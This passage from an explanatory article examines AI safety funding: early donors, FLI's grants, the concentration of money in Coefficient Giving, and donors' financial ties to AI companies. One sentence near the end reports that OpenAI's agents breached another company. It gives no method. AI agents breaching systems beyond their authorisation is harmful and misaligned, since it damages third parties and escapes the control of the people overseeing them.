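It is much less plausible that the early gifts steered AI research as a whole. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) credits AI researchers themselves with much of the attention to safety, and counts more than 8,000 signatures on the open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. FLI organised that letter, so donors had some part in it. But FLI funded only 37 teams, so nearly all the signatories cannot have had a grant from it to protect.

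Political influence is even harder to trace to money. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of the community's relevance in a US Senate group's AI policy plan, which included a section on guarding against risks. But the plan appeared almost nine years after FLI announced its grants, and AI had changed so much by then that legislators had many other reasons to worry.

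If the early donors changed the direction of AI, they probably did so mainly through the money they put into laboratories building it, which far exceeded the few million dollars they gave to people studying its dangers. Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, according to Forbes India, almost three times Farquhar's forecast for the entire AI safety field that year.

#### Dependence on a few donors

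Funding has grown but remains concentrated, with Coefficient Giving providing about 72 per cent of the 2025 total. Coefficient Giving argues that other donors could correct its blind spots, and it admits that it was slow to expand its funding for technical safety research. It also says that a policy group's funding sources affect the group's influence, and that many of its own main grantees want no single donor to provide more than half of their budget.

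The donors' fortunes now depend more on AI too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is tied to AI. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, provided some of this scrutiny when it helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had breached another company. This dependence was a smaller problem before 2016 because Thiel, Musk and Tallinn had made their first fortunes outside AI, though all three had also profited from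 the sale of DeepMind.
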